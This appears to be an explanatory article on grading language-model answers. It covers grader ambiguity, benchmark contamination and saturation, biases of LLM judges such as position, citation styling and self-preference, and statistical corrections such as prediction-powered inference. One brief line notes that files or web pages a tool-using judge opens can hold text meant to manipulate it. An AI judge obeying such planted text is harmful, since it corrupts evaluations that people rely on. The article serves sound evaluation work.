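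In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a grading task indeterminate when an item can have several correct grades. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the culture it appears in, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a long reply is more helpful than a short one. Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice, in which each grader picks one option, with response sets, in which each grader ticks every option they find reasonable.

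Forced choice hides the difference between disagreement and ambiguity. Suppose 60% of graders pass an answer. Perhaps 60% of them are sure that it is right and the others are sure that it is wrong. Or perhaps every grader finds both verdicts reasonable, and 60% happen to pick "right". The votes are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues describe how the votes arise with a product of matrices:

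votes = F × E × (what graders would endorse after careful thought)

E describes lapses of attention, and F describes how graders choose when they find more than one option acceptable. Collecting more votes measures the left-hand side more precisely but does not reveal F. Without knowing both E and F, nobody can infer from the votes what the graders think.

In the running example, suppose 145 of the 200 answers are clearly right, 25 are clearly wrong, and 30 could reasonably get either grade. If the experts pass half of the unclear answers, the score is 80%. If they pass 80% of them, it is 84.5%, and if they pass 20%, it is 75.5%. The answers and the experts' opinions of them are the same in each case, and only the leniency on unclear answers differs. The spread between these scores is nearly as wide as the sampling error on 200 labels, and grading more answers would not reduce the spread.

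The same problem affects the choice of a model judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments. The usual method, which compares the models' ratings with forced-choice labels, selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for indeterminacy. A judge can score well under the usual method because it resolves unclear cases the way the human graders do, even if it is worse at telling which cases are unclear.

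The team can add an "either" option and report a range, here 72.5% to 87.5%. It can also write stricter instructions that specify how to label the unclear cases. The experts will then agree more often, but the score will depend on the rules the team chose.

### How test sets age

Once questions are public, they can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions and is 80% accurate on the rest, it scores 82%, and the score alone doesn't show that memorisation added two points. HLE's organisers therefore list models released after the exam separately, because their developers had access to the questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on the original list, while GPT-5 scored 25.3% on the later one. Much of the rise surely comes from better models, but the scores alone can't show how much. The organisers also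 keep a private set of questions, which can help detect models with inflated scores on the public ones.

Wrong answer keys can help expose leaked test data, because a model that works out its own answers is unlikely to match them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the faulty labels 78% of the time, while the other reward models agreed with them 38% of the time. Its training data may have included the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public test sets. The models' answers don't show which explanation is right.

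Test sets also become outdated without any leak, because models get too good for them. *ATLAS* reports that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from under 10% to over 90% in three years. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, lasted about six months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, using a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, so whether models can still improve on the test depends on how testers run it.

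OpenAI also reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which has 43 problems, so a better model could solve at most about one more. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and deleted 7, and without those changes testers could not have seen that models had reached this ceiling. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original version and would have seemed to have plenty of room for improvement.

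Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. It also gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. Private questions leak more slowly, but outsiders can't check their answer keys. FutureHouse could find errors in HLE because its questions were public. Each replacement must also be harder than the set it replaces, so it needs scarcer experts and a stricter difficulty filter, which lets through a larger share of wrong answer keys.

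### When the model knows more than the grader

Experts can sometimes check an answer that they could not have produced. Finding the two prime factors of a 300-digit number can be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give the number. A counterexample to a conjecture can be just as easy to check.

An expert can check a written proof line by line, but this is slow, and the expert can miss a subtle gap. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems right in the second batch of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, so the count was not settled even for so few answers. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Epoch AI used AI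 to write 18 of the 68 formal statements for its test on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It warns that these 18 may contain errors because its staff are not experts in the formal language.

When an answer comes without reasoning, an expert has to solve the problem to grade it. *ATLAS* notes that experts got 65% of GPQA questions right and skilled non-experts with web access got 34%. An expert who graded answers by solving those questions would often mark a right answer wrong. Land and Bikel did not try to judge GPQA's answer keys in their audit and treated them as correct.

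Long, open-ended work is also hard to grade because the grader may lack the information needed to judge it. A lawyer can check every case that a memo cites, but will notice a missing case only if they already know it exists. Evidence of whether a business strategy or medical advice was good may not be available for years. Experts still outperform models on some of this work. For example, none of the six models that Hong tested on Epoch's own tasks met the standard for an employee.

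Grading errors become a problem when graders make more mistakes than the model. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, and experts grade both right and wrong answers correctly 95% of the time. They fail 49 of the right answers and 19 of the 20 wrong ones, so the model's measured accuracy is 93.2% instead of 98%. Of the 68 answers they fail, 72% are right, so a team that read them to find the model's weaknesses would mostly find grading mistakes.

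## Using a model to grade the answers

A language model can grade all 5,000 of the team's answers in an afternoon. If each answer and its instructions come to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model has to read 10 million tokens. Reading them would cost between $1.50 and $50 at the list prices of the 21 models that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested as judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Experts who charge $100 an hour and take 20 minutes per answer would cost about $167,000.

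The practice became popular with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 expert votes on which of two replies was better, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the votes recorded which reply people preferred, and the team wants to know which answers are right. A judge can predict preferences well and still be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

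### What the judge sees

With the simplest prompt, the grading model reads a question and one answer and judges whether the answer is right. With a pairwise prompt, it reads two answers and judges which is better, or whether they tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairs can reveal differences too subtle for separate grades, but that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs for every question. A preference also doesn't show how good either answer is, since one of two wrong answers can still win. So the team needs separate grades to learn how good its model is, and can use pairs to compare it with the old one.

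The judge also needs any material that the answer should agree with, such as a source document or the user's instructions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same judges with and without this material. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once it saw the passages too, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

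Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of giving the judge the source on LLM-AggreFact, a set of statements to check against source texts. One measure of a judge is Youden's J, the share of right answers it passes plus the share of wrong ones it fails, minus 1. J is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Three judges had a J between 0.13 and 0.17 without the source, and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of judge affected J far less than the source did. In another of their tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the text found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

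A judge that lacks this material can make answers worse if the model uses its comments to revise them. In a test of instruction following, the model's answers at first met 84% of the constraints. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the task, they met 70%. When Kumar and colleagues told the model to revise without giving it any comments, its answers met 87%.

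Reference answers help when a question has one right answer but can hurt when it has many. On news summaries, giving the judge the original article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that point to a real error), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A likely reason is that the judge treats differences from the reference as mistakes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes this with questions about Korean law. When the official answer was short, the judge tended to mark down answers that gave more specific detail.

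Raw data can also mislead a judge. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested judges on vague financial questions, where a model can easily report a real figure that answers a different question. A strong judge passed 4 of 70 wrong answers when it did not see the data and 28 when it did. The comparison was unplanned and covered few questions, but a plausible explanation is that a figure looks right if it appears in the data. In a related test, a mechanical check for whether the figure appeared in the data passed 31 of 35 misleading answers. Adding a dictionary to the data made the judge stricter again.

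A rubric breaks the grade into separate requirements. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stating the requirements reduced false alarms more than anything else they added to the prompt. However, a rubric only lists what a good answer must contain. If one requirement is "gives the correct dose", the judge still needs the correct dose to check the answer against.

### The verdict, the judge and the prompt

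A pass-or-fail verdict suits the team because the share of answers that pass estimates the accuracy the team wants to measure. A score from 1 to 10 preserves more detail but needs a pass mark, and a mark that works for some models can fail for others, as happened with the Remote Labor Index judge.

The judge should be good at the kind of question the team is asking, and public rankings of judges are a poor guide to that. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on three benchmarks, and more than half moved by four or more places from one benchmark to another. The team can instead try several candidates on its 200 expert-graded answers. Choosing a judge from a different developer than the model under test also helps, for reasons explained below.

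Worked examples in the prompt can make verdicts more consistent. When Zheng and colleagues added three, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders 77.5% of the time, up from 65%. The longer prompts cost four times as much, and Zheng and colleagues warned that more consistent verdicts may not be more accurate.

When the judge compares two answers, the team should run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. The cautious rule is to count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise to record a tie. Alternatively, the team can randomise the order and judge each pair once, which takes half as many calls. Over many pairs, this stops the judge's position bias from favouring either model, but many individual verdicts will still be wrong.

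Calling the judge repeatedly with the same prompt shows how random its verdicts are. Studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. A majority vote over several calls removes some of this randomness, but a judge with a systematic error will probably pass the same wrong answer on every call.

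### Position, length and style

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that the order of two answers could decide which one a judge model preferred. They gave judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped their order. Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts for only 24% of the pairs, and favoured whichever answer came first for 75%. The researchers suspected that this came from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but did not test either idea.

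In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured the same bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the answer in one position. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with 8.3 for GPT-5.4. If the team used the Qwen judge and always put the new model's answer in the same position, two equally good models could appear to win 69% and 31% of the comparisons. The bias also tends to grow when the answers are harder to judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed the typical judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from a harder benchmark.

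Some earlier judges also strongly favored longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.01) between the verdicts of 2026 judges and the difference in length between answers. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than padding because the longer answer in an ordinary pair may also differ in quality. The team can repeat the padding test on its own answers in a few minutes.

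Current judges are more vulnerable to the appearance of evidence. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) made pairs of answers with the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie, and added source titles and similar markings to one answer in each pair. On one set of 200 pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the markings 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. Extra length alone did not explain the effect, and the judges' written reasons often described the answer with the markings as better supported or easier to verify. The team can test for this by adding such markings to some answers, without changing their content, and counting how many verdicts change.

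### Changes to the prompt or the judge

The obvious remedy for a style bias is to tell the judge to ignore style. Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a strict instruction to disregard citations and declare ties. In one set of pairs, where the undecorated answer was slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 50.5% of the time with the plain prompt and never with the strict ones.

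The stricter prompts also led the judges to call ties between answers with a real but moderate difference in quality, which human annotators had confirmed. A strict prompt can therefore hide the kind of small improvement that a developer hopes to see between two versions of a model, though the judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. A two-call procedure worked better, in which the judge's model first rewrote both answers without their citations and then compared the rewritten versions. This recovered at least 96.5% of the correct preferences but took twice as many calls.

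Since the wording matters this much, the team should try two or three judge prompts that it would have been willing to use. If those prompts give raw scores of 81%, 84% and 88%, the choice of prompt adds far more uncertainty than the half a percentage point of sampling error from grading 5,000 answers.

The judge model can also change even if the prompt stays the same. Bavaresco (2025) warns that companies may retrain or retire closed models at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid. Norman and colleagues add that these updates sometimes happen without notice. They ran all their tests within five weeks, so they could not measure how much a judge changes over time.

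Even a small change in the judge could mislead the team. The lenient judge from the running example passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a score of 84%. If an update to the judge reduced the 40% to 30%, the score would fall to 82% and the team might conclude that its model had become worse. The team can guard against this by regrading a fixed set of old answers with each new batch. If the verdicts on the old answers change by more than they normally vary between repeated calls, the judge has drifted. A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem, because the team can keep using the same copy.

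### Self-preference and shared mistakes

Models used as judges often favour their own answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. They had too little data to be sure that the models were favouring themselves, and GPT-3.5 showed no such preference.

Part of the effect comes from the model names attached to the answers. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for every title. Without names, the three chose their own posts 50%, 45% and 47% of the time. These shares total 142%, but would have totaled about 100% if all three models had applied the same standard.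 With the correct model names on the posts, Gemini chose its own only 11% of the time. When its posts carried Claude's name, it chose them 51% of the time. Thirty posts are too few to trust the exact figures, but the changes are large and names are easy to remove.

The three models favoured their own posts even when the names were hidden, so hiding names does not remove the whole problem. Using a different model as judge does not fully solve it either, because a judge that has learned something false will tend to pass any answer that repeats it, whichever model wrote the answer.

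*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests for this effect using CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would have. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is

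observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, and the sum runs over all the options. This is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Now let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has k options, independent models would agree this often:

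expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct option. The other covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. Then

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree.

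For example, suppose two models are each certain of their answers and 80% accurate on questions with four options. Both are right on 72% of the questions and both are wrong on 12%. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they give the same wrong answer on 9% of the questions, the observed agreement is 0.81 and CAPA is 0.45. If their wrong answers always differ, the observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is 0.19. Error consistency, an older measure, depends only on whether each model is right or wrong, so it equals 0.5 in both cases. Whether the wrong answers match is important for judging, because a judge is most likely to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

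Goel and colleagues selected 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models answered them first as multiple choice, to measure their accuracy and their similarity to the judges, and then as free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble the better judges, which could explain some of this correlation, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

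These are correlations, so a shared style could explain part of the effect. Whatever the cause, the bias can reverse a comparison between a model that resembles the judge and one that doesn't. The team can test for it by running the judge on expert-graded answers from both models. If the judge passes 50% of one model's wrong answers and 25% of the other's, it is favouring the first model.

### Questions that the judge cannot solve

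The most serious problem when grading capable models is that the judge may be unable to answer the question correctly. Without a reference answer, it has to solve the question itself or go by how plausible the answer looks. It may then pass a wrong answer that is well written, or fail a right one because its own solution is wrong.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade a pair of answers to each of ten mathematics questions. It graded each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 verdicts it accepted a wrong answer as right. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced this to 6, and including a reference solution reduced it to 3. Some of the questions were elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it.

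*No Free Labels* (2025) tested model judges using BFF-Bench, a set of expert-written finance questions, and 1,200 model answers graded by people. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, judges did badly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a correct reference written by a person greatly improved their agreement with the human graders and reduced self-preference. The drop in self-preference makes sense if part of that bias comes from judges making the same mistakes as the answers they grade, since the reference contradicts those mistakes.

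A reference is itself a label, so writing references brings back some of the work that using a judge was meant to avoid. That work is worthwhile for a fixed benchmark, because the same references can be used to grade every model. But the team's 5,000 answers are all to different questions, so it would need 5,000 references. Writing even 200 would probably take the experts longer than grading 200 answers. And if a reference is wrong, the judge will tend to fail correct answers that contradict it.

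Judges are also least reliable on the questions where the team most needs them, because a strong model's mistakes are mostly on hard questions. Suppose the judge can solve 90% of the questions the team's model got right, but only 30% of those the model got wrong. Suppose also that the judge grades perfectly on questions it can solve, and passes 80% of answers to the rest because they look plausible.

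| | Answers | Judge can solve | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,920 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 300 | 560 |

The raw judge score is 4,480 out of 5,000, or 89.6%, which is almost ten points too high. The judge misses more than half of the mistakes, mostly the difficult ones. If the next model stops making the easy mistakes, the judge will catch an even smaller share of the rest.

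JudgeBench was designed to test judges on correctness. Each item is a pair of answers to a problem in an area such as mathematics or coding, and one answer is objectively better. The table compares some of Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench with the same judges' results on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. Both sets of results are the judges' rates of agreement with the labels.

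| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

On MT-Bench, the best judge of early 2026 looks barely better than GPT-4o. But on JudgeBench, GPT-4o is wrong about a third of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than 4%. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may do even better in normal use.

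JudgeBench dates from 2024, and today's models can probably solve most of its problems. Judges' high scores on it therefore show that they grade well when they can solve the question, but not that they can check correctness in general. The scores don't measure how a judge performs on questions at the limit of current models, where it is usually no more capable than the model it is grading.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) offers some evidence on harder, professional material. It tested models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy on questions of legal knowledge when it could retrieve relevant texts, but earned 37 points out of 100 on the written judgment. Another model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. These models are now old, but the results fit the explanation above that a model that can't write a sound judgment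 is also poor at grading one.

To test its own judge, the team can have it answer the 200 expert-graded questions without seeing the model's answers, and have the experts check its solutions. The team then compares the judge's grading error rate on the questions it solved with its rate on those it failed. If the judge grades well only on questions it can solve, a high agreement rate on easy questions is weak evidence that it grades hard ones well.

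### What references and tools repair

When the judge is given the correct answer, grading is mostly reading comprehension, which current models do very well. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave a judge the correct answers to factual questions and compared its verdicts with a human annotator's. The two agreed 98.0% of the time on questions with a single answer, 99.3% on questions with several, and 100% on ambiguous ones. A word-matching program could not do this, because a right answer may use different words or list only some of the acceptable items.

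Judges can also do well on specialised material if someone has spelled out what a right answer contains. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) used a judge to check answers about the European Union's AI Act against a list of criteria for each question. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 verdicts in a sample, though the true agreement rate could still be as low as 93% by the Wilson formula. Agreement was 88.3% on the Korean legal questions in *Beyond Case Law*. That judge marked detailed answers too harshly and often passed generic ones that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

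Tools can help a judge when nobody has written a reference answer. The judge can run a program to see whether it works, or check a dose against the current prescribing information. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge agentic if it carries out specific checks like these and uses the results in its verdict. Asking several copies of a model for the same overall score does not count, even if each copy has a different name and personality. The most common tools in the survey were for running code and searching for information.

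The gains from agentic judges are uneven. On RM-Bench, whose paired answers differ subtly in correctness, an agentic judge called TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, ten points more than the best judge without tools. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, slightly less than the best judge without tools. Four other agentic judges scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench, about the same as guessing. All of these were small models, far weaker than those at the top of the previous table. The benchmarks also consist of fixed pairs of texts, so finding outside evidence does little to raise a judge's score. You et al. conclude that the field needs tests in which such evidence matters.

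Tools also introduce new errors. A judge can check the wrong claim, find a poor source or misread a result, and its verdict will then look better supported than it is. A web page or file that the judge opens can contain text meant to manipulate it. Each extra step also takes time and money, so it makes sense to use tools only for answers that the judge can't grade by reading alone.

### Agreement, consistency and validity

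A judge's agreement rate with experts can look impressive for uninteresting reasons. The team's lenient judge agrees with the experts on 88% of answers. But because 80% of the answers are right, a judge that passed everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The experts pass 80% of the answers and the lenient judge passes 84%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16, or 70.4%. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.59 for the lenient judge and 0 for a judge that passes everything.

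Norman and colleagues found agreement rates between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench, but κ only between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. That explains only part of the gap, because correcting 85% agreement for chance at that rate gives a κ of about 0.78. Their agreement rate leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and κ probably includes them. If so, much of the gap comes from disagreement about ties. This is a reason for the team to check which items an agreement rate leaves out.

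Consistency is even less informative on its own. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges several times on the same pairs, and Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest position bias and was one of the worst judges on JudgeBench. A judge can be both consistent and biased; one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring position bias and κ as well, on at least two benchmarks, before relying on a judge.

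Comparing a judge with experts is harder when the experts disagree with each other. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 people with business and management experience in Europe, who wrote 413 tasks based on real cases. These experts then spent more than 4,000 hours grading the answers of six models. Two experts graded each answer, and a model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, filled in the same grading forms.

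The judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. It was between 0.47 and 0.51 for the judge and an expert, and between 0.34 and 0.43 for two experts. This sounds like evidence that the judge is the better grader, but it could have a simpler cause. If each expert's grades contain a lot of random variation, two experts will disagree often, and a steadier grader will agree with each of them more. A steady grader can still have a bias, as the average scores show:

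| Model | Rubric score (1 to 5), experts | Rubric score, judge | Checklist items met, experts | Checklist items met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

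The judge put the six models in the same order as the experts, so it would have been good enough for ranking them. But it exaggerated the differences between them. On the rubric, it scored the three best models too high and the three worst too low, which widened the gap between first and last from 1.1 points to 1.8. On the checklist, it scored Fable 5 about one point too low and Mistral Large more than ten points too low. Adding the same number of points to every model's score would therefore not correct these errors.

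## Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

The team can also use its 200 expert grades to correct a judge that grades all 5,000 answers. The 200 answers that both the experts and the judge have graded, called the calibration set, show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

### How a judge's errors distort the score

A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Its raw score counts the right answers it passes and the wrong answers it should have failed:

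expected raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the team replaces its lenient judge with one that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A model with 80% accuracy then scores 0.72 + 0.06, or 78%, which is close to its true accuracy. A model with 60% accuracy scores 0.54 + 0.12, or 66%, so the measured gap between the two models is 12 points instead of 20.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

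expected raw score = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.6 here. If the judge has the same error rates on every model, the gap it measures between any two models is the true gap multiplied by J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with these error rates as its main example. The judge's two kinds of error cancel only for a model with 75% accuracy, so it scores less accurate models too high and more accurate ones too low.

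Since J is at most 1, a judge whose error rates are the same for every model can shrink the gap between two models but never widen it. The judge in the EuroExec study widened the gap between the first and last models from 24 points to 34 on the checklist items, so its error rates must have differed between models. One popular correction, discussed below, assumes that they are the same for every model.

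### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a solution, which is to solve the formula above for θ:

θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 80% model this gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.48 / 0.60, which is 80%. For the other model it gives 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%.

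The team doesn't know the judge's error rates, so it estimates them from the calibration set. Suppose the experts pass 158 of the 200 answers. The judge passes 140 of those 158 and 12 of the 42 that the experts failed, so its estimated sensitivity is 88.6%, its estimated specificity is 71.4% and J is again 0.60. The judge passes 78% of the other 4,800 answers, which gives a corrected score of 82.3%, about two points above the true accuracy.

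The miss comes from sampling error, which the correction magnifies. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, which is 1.67 here and would be 10 if J were 0.1. The specificity estimate also uses only 42 wrong answers, and a better model would produce even fewer.

A confidence interval for the corrected accuracy has to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in its raw score. Lee and colleagues tested such an interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies. Each simulation used 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 200. At every accuracy, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy where the judge's errors cancel out.

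### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the judge's two error rates. It measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. On the 200 graded answers, the experts pass 79% and the judge passes 76%, so the judge is three points too harsh. Adding those three points to its 78% on the other answers gives 81%:

PPI = judge's score on the ungraded answers + (experts' score − judge's score on the graded answers)

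If the graded answers are chosen at random, the judge has the same expected score on both groups. However bad the judge is, the two judge terms then cancel on average and leave the experts' expected score, which is θ.

The same sum in a different order suggests an improvement:

PPI = experts' score + (judge's score on the ungraded answers − judge's score on the graded ones)

This version starts from the experts' 79% and adjusts for the luck of the draw. The judge passed 76% of the graded answers but 78% of the rest, which suggests that the graded ones were slightly worse than average. PPI raises the estimate by the full two points, although the judge makes mistakes and part of the difference is noise. PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ (lambda):

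PPI++ = experts' score + λ × (judge's score on the ungraded answers − judge's score on the graded ones)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the weight that gives the smallest variance. For pass-or-fail verdicts it depends on how much a pass from the judge raises the chance that an answer is right. When the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 grades a model with 80% accuracy, 92.3% of the answers it passes are right (0.72 / 0.78), as are 36.4% of those it fails (0.08 / 0.22). The difference is 0.56. So if the judge passes two points more of one group than of another, the group's accuracy is likely to be about 1.1 points higher, not two. The best weight is slightly lower than 0.56 because the judge's score on the ungraded answers is also an estimate:

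λ = 4,800 / 5,000 × 0.56 = 0.54

PPI++ then gives 79% + 0.54 × 2 points, or about 80.1%. In practice the team has to estimate λ from its 200 graded answers, which gives almost the same result here.

The Rogan–Gladen correction turns out to be a version of the same formula. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it is equivalent to a weight of 1/J. The four ways of using the team's 200 grades therefore differ only in how much they trust the judge:

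| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 0 | 79.0% | 2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.54 | 80.1% | 2.3 points |
| PPI | 1 | 81.0% | 2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 82.3% | 4.1 points |

The estimates come from one sample, and PPI++ came so close to 80% partly by luck, so the standard errors are a better comparison. Plain PPI barely improves on using the expert grades alone, and the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using them alone. Lee and colleagues, who recommend Rogan–Gladen, found the same for all seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. PPI++ does best, but its advantage is limited however many judge verdicts are added.

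Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The gap is large for weak judges. They took people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models on Chatbot Arena, used a random 10% of them (about 40 to 50 votes per pair of models) as the calibration set, and repeated this 1,000 times with two weak judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The intervals around the judges' raw scores were narrow, but for some pairs they never contained the true win rate.

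PPI++ copes with a useless judge because λ falls to about zero, which leaves the expert grades alone.

### Sharing one calibration set between models

Rogan–Gladen's one real advantage is that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, the team can measure them once and reuse them for each new model without paying for more grades.

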